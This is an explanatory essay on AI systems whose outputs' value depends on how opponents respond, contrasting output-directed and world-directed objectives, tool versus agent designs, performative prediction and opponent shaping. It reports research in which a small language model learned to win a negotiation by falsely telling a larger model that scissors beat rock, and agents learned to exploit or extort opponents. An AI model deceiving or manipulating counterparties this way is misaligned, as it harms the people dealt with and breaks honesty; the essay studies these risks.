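# AI tasks whose value depends on how opponents respond: litigation, negotiation, trading and marketing

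## Aiming at a good output and aiming at a result

AI systems can write legal briefs, make offers in negotiations, trade stocks and produce advertisements. The value of a brief depends on how the judge rules, an offer on whether the counterparty accepts, a trade on how other traders move the price, and an advertisement on whether customers buy. Such tasks are awkward for one long-standing proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. The proposal is to build systems that aim only to produce a good answer or document, and to leave changing the world to the people who use them. This is easy to picture for a route planner but harder for a system that writes legal arguments, because the whole purpose of a legal argument is to persuade a judge.

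Suppose a law firm asks an AI system to write the best brief it can, a brief being the written argument a party files with a court. "Best" could mean that the brief scores highest on stated standards, such as real citations that support its claims, sound reasoning and a length within the court's limit. It could also mean that the brief is the most likely to win. One document will often satisfy both meanings, but they can conflict when, say, an old precedent hurts the client's case and the opposing lawyer may not find it. Stated standards can still require the brief to address the precedent. A system that ranks drafts by their chance of winning would have to weigh how likely anyone is to notice if the brief left it out. A brief can also meet every standard and still lose because the law favours the other side.

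On the first reading, the system has an output-directed objective, which it meets if what it produces has certain features, such as accuracy and sound reasoning in a brief. On the second, it has a world-directed objective, which it meets only if certain later events happen, such as a win in court. The two differ in when success can be checked. As soon as the system hands over the brief, someone with the case file and a law library can check the citations and reasoning, but nobody can check whether the brief wins until the court rules.

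Safety researchers care whether a system aims at a good document or at winning, because many things besides a good document raise the chance of winning, such as leverage over a witness or enough money to outlast the opponent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates the general argument that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system that optimises for a goal will tend to acquire them as subgoals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the same research programme, counts persuasion among the useful skills, including persuading people against their own interests. A system that aims only at a good document seems to have no such reason to seek power or influence, since influence over the judge doesn't change whether a citation supports a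 claim.

### Tools and agents

The proposal took shape in an argument about whether to fund AI safety work. In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was questioning Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, a small group that worried about powerful AI. In their emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky contrasted an AI "designed to bring about an outcome" with one "simply designed to report". He sketched the reporting kind in two lines of code, which feed some data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function and then print the prediction.

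In 2012 he developed this into a public criticism of the institute, which appears on the forum LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the runners-up. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he argued that there is no reason to expect it to deceive the user. It might still rank the wrong option first by mistake if it misinterpreted the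 question. If more data would improve the answer, the tool could report that too and leave people to collect it.

Tallinn had already raised two difficulties. A question-answering system may have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. A tool is also only as safe as what it is connected to, because a trivial "master" program could repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out each reply. Karnofsky granted that such a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, though he thought a human would be the one to misuse it.

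Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered the essay later in 2012. He allowed that a tool of this kind might turn out to be the right design, but he objected that "just show the user a plan" sounds safe only while it is stated in English. A real planner cannot check every possible plan, and a person often cannot follow why it chose the one it did, so somebody has to specify what makes an explanation good. One candidate is that the explanation should bring the user's beliefs about the consequences closer to the truth, but then the program is choosing its words for their effect on a human mind. He borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and dies. The disease is gone at no cost, and the reply was accurate because it caused the death it predicted.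 Scoring the program on how good the user finds the final outcome also fails, because a false explanation might lead the user to that outcome more reliably than a true one.

He also disputed that most software gives advice. A computer reallocates its memory without a person's approval, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the harm from waiting for a person outweighs the benefit of the person's judgement.

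Much of the disagreement is about the display step. In Google Maps, programmers wrote that step by hand, and the program does not try out different displays to see which one gets drivers to turn left. With a brief, the whole job is to produce an explanation for a reader. Karnofsky's distinction also concerns who acts, whereas the two readings of "best brief" concern what P measures. A tool in his sense could set P to the probability of winning, print the top-ranked brief, and leave a lawyer to file it. It would have taken no action itself and had no reason to mislead its user. But the judge is not its user, and the search would have ranked the drafts by their effect on the judge. Travel time is also a fact about the world, but a road does not respond to the route as a judge responds to a brief.

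Karnofsky later abandoned much of his position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once considered the tool–agent distinction a strong candidate for explaining why experts seemed so unworried about AI, and wrote that he had since changed his view. His longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives the technical reason that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, while the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects them to be less capable and less valuable than agents.

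### Preferences about the future and preferences about other things

A system can aim partly at a good output and partly at a result. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. Someone with the first kind chooses between actions by how things stand once the action is over, and typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the action.

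His illustration reuses a restaurant customer from an essay by Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap one pizza for another, then another cent to swap again, and keeps going round in a circle. If the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table, this wastes money. But if the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, the same behaviour is a skilful way to buy cheap entertainment. An observer can't tell which is the case just by watching the swaps.

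Byrnes was interested in corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people shut it down or change its goals without resisting. He sketched a system that scores each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average. Unlike the paperclip score, the control score can't be a ranking of future states, because a plan that disempowers people now and restores their control later would violate the control criterion but reach the same end state as a plan that keeps them in control throughout.

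A lawyer's usual instructions are mixed in this way. "Win, and don't mislead the court" combines a preference about the future with a constraint on how that future comes about. A firm could, in principle, ask an AI system for both. How well that works depends on how much winning conflicts with the constraint, and on whether anyone can state the constraint precisely. Byrnes conceded that it is a hard open question how such a system would learn "the humans will remain in control", and what it would do in strange cases where the concept breaks down. A commenter pressed him to define the term mathematically, if only for a toy environment. The same demand would apply to "don't mislead". Byrnes also accepted that an AI that cares only about future states will be better at bringing them about than one that also cares about other things, and he rejects the idea that people can build a powerful general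 AI that never acts on preferences about the distant future.

### Knowing, predicting and influencing

A system that aims at a good output can still know about people. Three abilities are often confused here.

Knowing about other actors is the most innocent. If a judge has ruled twice that a doctrine does not apply to leases, a brief about a lease that overlooks those rulings is worse by any sensible standard. Predicting goes further, for example by estimating how likely the judge is to grant the motion given a particular draft. Such a forecast can be honest even though it concerns someone's reaction to the system's own work. Influencing begins when the system, or the person running it, generates forty drafts, gets a forecast for each, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The predictor may be the same in the last two cases, but when influencing, the system or person selects a draft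 for its effect on the judge.

This is Tallinn's master program at the scale of a law office. Bengio and colleagues draw the boundary in the same place in their current version of the idea. They propose a predictor that models agents, including deceptive ones, and forecasts the effects of its own answers, but does not choose answers to bring about those effects. They require its training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that every update depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, and that developers may not choose between versions of the model by how well things went after release. They say that none of this stops someone from building an agent around the predictor.

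Even a disinterested forecast can influence the people it describes. If a company reads a forecast that it will settle a lawsuit, it may settle because of the forecast, and a forecast that it will fight on might also have come true. When several forecasts would each confirm themselves, the predictor cannot use accuracy to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the surrounding code, which applies explicit criteria that people can audit. That seems the right place for it, though it is still a choice about which future to bring about.

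Whether a system has anything to gain from influence depends on how its designers score it, and there is a fairly exact way to check. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. To test for what they call an instrumental control incentive on opinions, hold the actual posts fixed, but give the user the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced. If the expected score changes, so that

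$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

and this holds for every optimal way of choosing posts, then shaping opinions is a means to the score. Here $U$ is the score, $X$ the opinions, and $X_d$ the opinions that the alternative choice $d$ would have caused. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the score.

The remedy that follows from the diagram is to score the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program then can't raise its score by changing those opinions, but it still has an incentive to find posts the user will like. This works only if the separate model's predictions don't absorb the effect of earlier posts. Path-specific objectives work on the same principle, counting an output's effects along some causal routes and ignoring the rest. Everitt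 and colleagues distinguish the incentive to change opinions from a response incentive, which exists when every optimal decision depends on some variable.

The judge's past rulings can shape the draft of the brief, and the draft can shape the next ruling. If the standards alone determine the score, the next ruling does not affect it. A system could therefore have read everything the judge ever wrote and still have an output-directed objective. Its brief will probably influence the judge, since good briefs do, but that influence is a side effect and does not raise the score.

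*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers another test, defining an agent as intending to influence something if it would be willing to act differently were that effect guaranteed anyway. If a favourable ruling were guaranteed, a system that aims at winning could file any draft, but a system that aims to meet the standards for a good draft would still prefer the accurate one.

These tests apply to the written objective, which a trained system may not match. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that rewarding a system in training does not establish that it explicitly maximises the reward in use, so anyone arguing from incentives has to say which decision criterion they have in mind and why it fits the system. A more practical problem is that somebody has to apply the standards. If human graders do it, a draft that impresses them scores well whether or not its reasoning is sound,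 so the score depends on the draft's effect on a person's opinion after all. Bengio and colleagues criticise training on human feedback in general because it rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluator. An output-directed objective for briefs would need graders who check the citations rather than just report how convinced they feel.

### A few terms from game theory

The judge, the opposing lawyer, a buyer and a rival's trading program are strategic actors, meaning that each chooses its response to an output to serve its own ends. The weather is not a strategic actor. An umbrella seller has to forecast rain, but the number of umbrellas in stock does not affect whether it rains.

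A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other party. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, but if the opponent switches to scissors, the best response becomes rock. Strategies form an equilibrium when no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, where everybody drives on the left, no single driver does better by moving to the right. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three throws at random with equal probability.

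In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two friends bet ten dollars on a match. In a general-sum game, both sides may gain or both may lose. The sale of a used car can leave buyer and seller better off, but if they haggle and fail to agree, both may have wasted their time. A lawsuit can have features of both kinds of game. A judgment for damages moves money from one party to the other, but legal fees reduce the total they have between them, so both may prefer to settle.

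The idea of a "best response" complicates the law firm's original request. In rock-paper-scissors, no throw is best until someone specifies what the other player will do. The quality of a brief also seems to depend partly on the opponent. Its citations stay accurate whoever reads it, but a list of standards for briefs would need to include answering the other side's strongest argument, and the other side decides what to argue, sometimes after reading the brief. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can define the best output without considering the opponent.

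## How an opponent's response enters the value of an output

The best output can be defined once someone writes down how the other side will react. Let $x$ be the output, such as a quantity of goods, a price or, more loosely, a draft of a brief. Let $r(x)$ be the response function, the rule that gives the other party's reaction to each output. The value of the output is then $V(x, r(x))$, where $x$ appears twice because an output can matter both in its own right and through the reaction it causes. A small change in the output changes its value at the rate

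$$\frac{dV}{dx} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial r}\,\frac{dr}{dx}.$$

The left-hand side is the total change in value per unit of change in the output. On the right, $\partial V/\partial x$ is the direct part, the change in value if the other party's response stays fixed. The other part comes from changes in the response. It is the product of $\partial V/\partial r$, the effect of the response on value, and $dr/dx$, the effect of the output on the response. Economists use the same split to study how a firm's investments affect its competitors, and *Strategic Investment*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Ellison, labels the two parts "direct" and "strategic". For the umbrella seller, whose stock does not affect the rain, $dr/dx$ is zero.

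The formula applies to smooth changes, but a judge either grants a motion or denies it. For jumps like that, the same split can be made in two steps. The first changes the output while holding the opponent's response fixed, and the second lets the response change too.

### Two firms in one market

Montagnana, in *Oligopoly Notes*, solves a standard model of two firms that sell the same product. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 120 minus the total quantity on sale. If one firm makes $x$ units and its rival makes $r$, the first firm's profit is

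$$V(x, r) = (120 - x - r)\,x.$$

The rival's profit is $(120 - x - r)\,r$, which is highest at $r(x) = 60 - x/2$. For every two extra units the first firm makes, the rival makes one fewer.

If each firm takes the other's quantity as given, both make 40, since the best reply to 40 is 40. The price is also 40, and each earns 1,600. Suppose the first firm can instead commit to a quantity that the rival sees before choosing its own. At 40 units, the direct part of the slope is $120 - 80 - 40 = 0$, so the first firm would gain nothing by changing its quantity if the rival's stayed the same. But the response part is $(-40)\times(-\tfrac{1}{2}) = 20$, so making more raises its profit. This remains true until it makes 60 units, where the direct part is −30 and the response part is +30. The rival then makes 30.

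| Situation | Firm makes | Rival makes | Price | Firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the other's quantity as given | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Firm makes 60, rival does not react | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Firm commits to 60, rival reacts | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Rival is gone | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3,600 | – |

If the rival didn't react, moving from 40 to 60 would cost the firm 400. The rival's cut from 40 to 30 brings in 600, for a net gain of 200. The firm therefore gains from anticipating the response by changing what the rival does. If the rival couldn't see the firm's quantity, knowing the response function would earn the firm nothing extra, and both would go back to making 40. The firm must also be unable to change its quantity later. Once the rival has settled on 30, the firm would rather make 45 and earn 2,025, so a rival that expected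 this would not have cut back so far.

Without the rival, the firm still makes 60 units, but its profit doubles, rising by 1,800. That increase is nine times what the firm gained by anticipating the rival's reply. The profit formula gives the same result whether the firm removes the rival through a friendly buyout or through sabotage.

Sometimes an output can keep the rival out of the market. Ellison analyses markets that a competitor must pay to enter. Suppose that entry costs 400 in the example above. If the first firm commits to 80 units, the rival's best reply is to sell 20 units at a price of 20. This earns 400, which only covers the entry fee, so the rival gains nothing by entering. If it stays out, the first firm sells its 80 units at 40 each, for 3,200. A program that could choose only a quantity, with no means of sabotage, would still find this strategy if it could predict the rival's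 entry decision.

Another of Ellison's cases comes closer to deception. Two firms are unsure how strong demand is, and each can see the market price but not the other's output. One firm can produce extra to lower the price and make demand look weak, which makes the other more likely to quit. In equilibrium the rival allows for the extra output and quits exactly when it would have with full information. The first firm still has to produce extra, because otherwise the price would be higher than the rival expects, and the rival would take that as a sign of strong demand and stay.

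The response part can also favour gentler behaviour. Lecture notes from Princeton University, following the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, set out four cases in which the strategic effect pushes investment above or below its non-strategic level. Ellison gives the example of a firm that promises to refund past customers if it later cuts its price. The promise gives the firm a reason to keep its price up, so its rival can also charge more and gains more than the firm does. Customers, who are not players in the model, pay the higher prices.

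### What remains of a brief

A client wants a brief to help win a favourable judgment or settlement. If the court's ruling and the opponent's behaviour stay fixed, rewriting the argument leaves the client no better off. Apart from the cost of writing, $\partial V/\partial x$ is therefore zero, and all the brief's practical value comes from other people's responses, chiefly the court's. If a designer deletes the response term to keep the system from trying to influence the judge, the slope is zero everywhere, and the system has nothing to optimise because blank pages score as well as a careful argument.

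Someone therefore has to supply a substitute score, $Q(x)$, for how well the document meets stated standards. Those standards will reflect some knowledge of how courts respond. For example, lawyers check citations partly because judges punish false ones. But that knowledge is general, and people build it into $Q$ before the system starts on the case. The system can't raise its score by finding this particular judge's blind spots, because the score doesn't depend on the ruling.

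Holding the response fixed causes different problems in some other tasks. If a seller's program assumes that the buyer will accept, the best asking price is infinite. If an advertiser's program assumes that sales are fixed, advertising only adds cost, so the best choice is not to advertise. The two-firm problem still has a sensible answer, because $(120 - x - r)\,x$ has a sensible maximum when $r$ is fixed. The same is true of a trade too small to have much price impact (effect on the market price). The stand-in matters most for the brief, because without it there is no way to tell a good brief from a bad one.

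The response term remains when a forecast of the court replaces the court itself. A system that picks the draft with the highest predicted chance of winning maximises $V(x, \hat r(x))$, where $\hat r$ is the forecast. The term also remains with a frozen simulated opponent if its replies vary with the draft. To remove it, the designer has to hold the reply itself constant, not just the rule that produces it.

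### Predictions that change what they predict

Accuracy looks like a safe thing to put in $Q$, but it can bring the response back in when the prediction affects the outcome. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the model's performative risk as its average error on that data:

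$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta),$$

where $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $Z$. The parameters appear twice, like $x$ in $V(x, r(x))$.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself bring about. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight, whereas optimality is a counterfactual comparison.

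Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the true chance. The stable forecast is about 63.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 70%, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. Despite being five points off, the optimal forecast has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.230 against 0.232, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. In general, if the chance of heads differs from 50% by $\mu$ when the forecast is 50%, and changes by $\varepsilon$ points for each point of forecast, the stable forecast differs from 50% by $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal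 one by $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

A forecaster scored only on accuracy can thus gain by steering what it forecasts. In the bank's case, it could gain by making borrowers either more certain to repay or more certain to default. Whether accuracy is an output-directed objective depends on whether the prediction can affect the outcome. A borrower's default is partly a reaction to the prediction. This isn't true of a legal citation, which is real or fake whatever the brief says about it.

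Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a model to the latest data, deploying it and collecting new data. Each fit treats the data as given, so it leaves out the response term. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process settles on a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the model. Without those conditions it may never settle. A firm in the two-firm market that repeatedly chose the best quantity against its rival's latest one would behave similarly. Starting from 60, it would move to 45, then to 41.25, and on towards 40, losing the leader's extra profit.

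Retraining of this kind does not reward a system for steering, which makes it attractive for safety, but the system's predictions can still have bad effects. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for a stable model converge on the one with the highest performative risk. Forecasts that match events closely may also have influenced them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that actively shape the data while no efficient test can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. If developers retrain several versions and keep the one that did best after release, they reintroduce the response term, which is why Bengio and colleagues forbid that kind of selection.

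People sometimes want a prediction to help bring about a particular outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this desire from the need for accuracy, and gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. If the warning works, the patient stays well and the prediction looks wrong.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

So far the response function has stayed fixed, but a rival can learn from experience, so today's output may also change the rule it uses to respond tomorrow. Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect opponent shaping and usually study it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other −3. In a single round, defecting scores higher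 whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, a player can do well with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, compared two kinds of learning program in this game. A naive learner adjusts its strategy in whatever direction raises its own return, and treats the other player's strategy as fixed. Their method, LOLA, instead asks what its return will be after the opponent's next learning step. This adds a term to the naive update:

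$$\left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 \cdot \delta\eta .$$

Here $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the two players' returns, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are their strategy parameters, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first factor measures how a change in the opponent's strategy would affect the LOLA player's return, so it corresponds to $\partial V/\partial r$. The second measures how the LOLA player's strategy changes the direction in which the opponent learns, so it corresponds to $dr/dx$.

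Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive pairs. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, it scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both scored better than the naive pairs, but the LOLA learner, which was shaping its opponent's learning, did better than its opponent.

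In matching pennies, a zero-sum game like rock-paper-scissors with two options, LOLA learners settled on choosing heads or tails at random. Foerster and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that exploiting an opponent's current habit brings an immediate gain but leaves the exploiter vulnerable once the opponent adapts. Anticipating an opponent's response can therefore also make an agent more restrained.

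LOLA was limited against real adversaries. The basic method reads the opponent's parameters, and it cooperated less reliably in a harder game when it had to estimate them from play. It also assumes that the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without adapting to being shaped. Later methods need less information. For example, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) did without an explicit model of the opponent's behaviour.

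The latest step is DUOS, a learning rule that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found by automated search in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Its training involved other learners, but during play it uses only its own experience and payoffs. It still had the highest normalised mean score in a tournament across five small games, against methods including some with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. Keeping a strategy secret during play is evidently weak protection against this kind of influence.

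### Opponent shaping by language-model agents

The first experiments with language models used small models and simple games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on a Google model with about two billion parameters. One agent, the shaper, updated its parameters after every five episodes of 20 rounds each, while its opponent updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of past results, so it could learn how its play affected the opponent's learning.

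In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest. In matching pennies, where neither side should have an edge, it won almost every round. A separate test showed that the extra information alone did not produce the effect.

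The same method helped both sides in a stag hunt, where two players do best if they coordinate on the larger prize. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each without a shaper, and both players earned 3.96 with one. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it did best under mutual cooperation, it led its opponent to cooperate. So in these games, the payoffs determined whether the shaper helped or exploited its opponent. The agents could only pick actions from a fixed set, though, and could not talk.

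*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can talk to each other. In one game, two players divide some coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values every coin at 10, while the other values them at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes a split. Both do best over time if they report their hands truthfully and give the coins to whoever values them more. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each agent for its own score, made models from several families greedy in this game and two others.

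The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to win, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, so the other side should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A similar experiment against GPT-5 nano, run only once, had the same result.

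The small model learned to influence its opponent from the reward alone, with no explicit term for influence and an opponent that was not learning. When a system tries different messages and training reinforces the ones that earn more, the earnings already include the opponent's reaction, so training follows the whole slope $dV/dx$ without anyone writing down the response function. LOLA adds the further effect on the opponent's learning. Outcome training (training on results such as wins or profit) includes the response term by default, so a designer who does not want it in the objective has to remove it deliberately.

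Piche and colleagues also tested a defence. LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. They therefore adapted a method that needs less computation, Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each update according to how well the agent has been doing and how its actions affect the other player. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators, punished greed, and forgave opponents who returned to cooperation. A new agent trained to beat them learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward. However, the agents took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, and two of eight training runs produced greedy agents.

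Agents that adapt within a conversation may not need special methods to shape each other's behaviour. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained small sequence models, the broad type of network behind language models, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a varied pool of opponents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The models learned to work out whom they were facing and adjust during the game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, a strategy that leaves the other player better off cooperating while the extorter takes the larger share. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such a model learned to extort it, but when two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The agents went back to defecting when the researchers removed the varied pool or told them at the start whom they were facing.

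These results are encouraging for two equally matched learners that meet many times. A court case fits those conditions much less well, since the judge is not competing for a payoff and the litigants may never meet again. The method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) may be closer to how a brief works, because it acts on the other party's beliefs rather than its strategy parameters. It improved behaviour in controlled games with mixed motives, but it was sensitive to technical details of training in richer games with hidden roles.

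Language models can still be poor at working out what an opponent thinks. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested several models in repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. In one small test, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, chose the best action 66.7% of the time from the history of play alone, and 96.3% of the time when it was told the opponent's true beliefs. Asking it to write down its estimate of those beliefs first did not reliably improve its forecasts. This weakness does little to rule out manipulation, because the small model that beat GPT-OSS-120B found its false claim by trial and error, and its training never required it to forecast what the other side believed.

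## Playing well without a model of the particular opponent

In some games a player can ignore the opponent's beliefs and habits and still play superbly. The clearest case is a zero-sum game between two players. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that each side in such a game, if the number of moves is finite, has a strategy with a guaranteed average result. His strategies can be mixed, which means that a player picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities. Write $x$ for one player's mixed strategy, $y$ for the opponent's, and $V(x, y)$ for the first player's average winnings. The minimax theorem is that

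$$\max_x \min_y V(x, y) = \min_y \max_x V(x, y) = v.$$

On the left, the first player announces her probabilities, though not the move they will produce, and the opponent picks the reply that hurts her most. In the middle expression, the opponent announces first. Without mixing, going first is often a handicap, since anybody who shows rock first will lose to paper. Von Neumann showed that mixing removes the handicap, so both orders give the same number $v$, the value of the game. A player whose strategy attains the maximum on the left averages at least $v$ against anyone, and a good enough opponent can hold her average to exactly $v$.

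For these games, the theorem gives "best" a definite meaning even though the result depends on a reply. In general an output $x$ is worth $V(x, r(x))$, so evaluating it requires knowing the response function $r$. Here the player can instead assume the most damaging reply to each strategy, which she can work out from the rules. The resulting score, $\min_y V(x, y)$, depends only on her own strategy, so an auditor who knew the rules but not her opponent could in principle check that she had chosen the best one. She also can't raise this score by changing the real opponent's behaviour, because the score doesn't depend on it. A minimax strategy therefore comes close to meeting an output-directed objective, even though the score takes possible replies into account.

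### What safe play gives up

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The value of the game is 0, and the minimax strategy is to choose among the three throws at random with equal probability. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. The minimax strategy averages 0 against this opponent, as it does against any other. But if the opponent notices the pattern and switches to scissors, the player who always plays paper loses 1 every round.

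Exploitability measures this danger. For a strategy $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{ex}(x) = v - \min_y V(x, y),$$

the shortfall from the game's value against the opponent best suited to beat $x$. Equal thirds has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. The rock-heavy strategy has an exploitability of 0.25, which is what the paper player wins from it.

A player can also compromise by limiting her possible loss before using a model of the opponent, as McCracken and Bowling proposed in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. Finding the most profitable strategy within such a limit was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors until 2007, when Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling presented an indirect method in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. Suppose a player has studied an old version of a poker program and expects the new version to play the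 same way in 75% of hands. She solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the old strategy 75% of the time and can do whatever hurts her most in the remaining 25%. Her equilibrium strategy in that game is called a restricted Nash response. Johanson and his co-authors proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the old version.

For the rock-heavy player and the same 75%, the calculation gives a strategy of paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third, and scissors never.

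| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Average against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The compromise earns two-thirds of the available profit at a third of the risk. Switching at random between "equal thirds" and "always paper" would be riskier for the same profit. To average 0.17, the player would have to choose "always paper" two-thirds of the time, and could then lose 0.67 a round.

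Poker programs show the same pattern. Johanson and colleagues tested strategies in a two-player form of Texas hold'em, measuring results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. A strategy built purely to beat a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost at least 305 to each of seven other programs. A near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60 but lost to none of the others. The restricted Nash response to A60 won 582 from it and never lost more than 45. It averaged 78 over all eight opponents, against 56 for the near-equilibrium program, but that lead came entirely from A60, and the near-equilibrium program did better on average against the other seven.

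*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as exploiting an opponent's mistakes without risking a result below the game's value. One such method, by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm and summarised in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), tracks how much the player has gained from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount. The method can't exploit anyone in rock-paper-scissors, because no throw loses on average to a player who chooses each throw a third of the time, so there are no gains to risk. Such gains are possible in poker, where a bad call can lose money even to a player who isn't trying to exploit it.

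A newer method checks the strategy itself. In Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a program computed each candidate strategy's exploitability, meaning its expected loss against the worst possible reply, and discarded any strategy that exceeded a set limit. Against one opponent in a small poker game, a restricted response captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the most profitable strategy's exploitability. If the program's estimate of its opponent is wrong, it loses some profit, but the limit on its expected losses still holds. Random switching based on the same estimates exceeded the limit almost fourteenfold. The program must search the whole game to find the worst reply, so the exact guarantee is available only in games small enough to search fully.

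### Libratus, Pluribus and what followed

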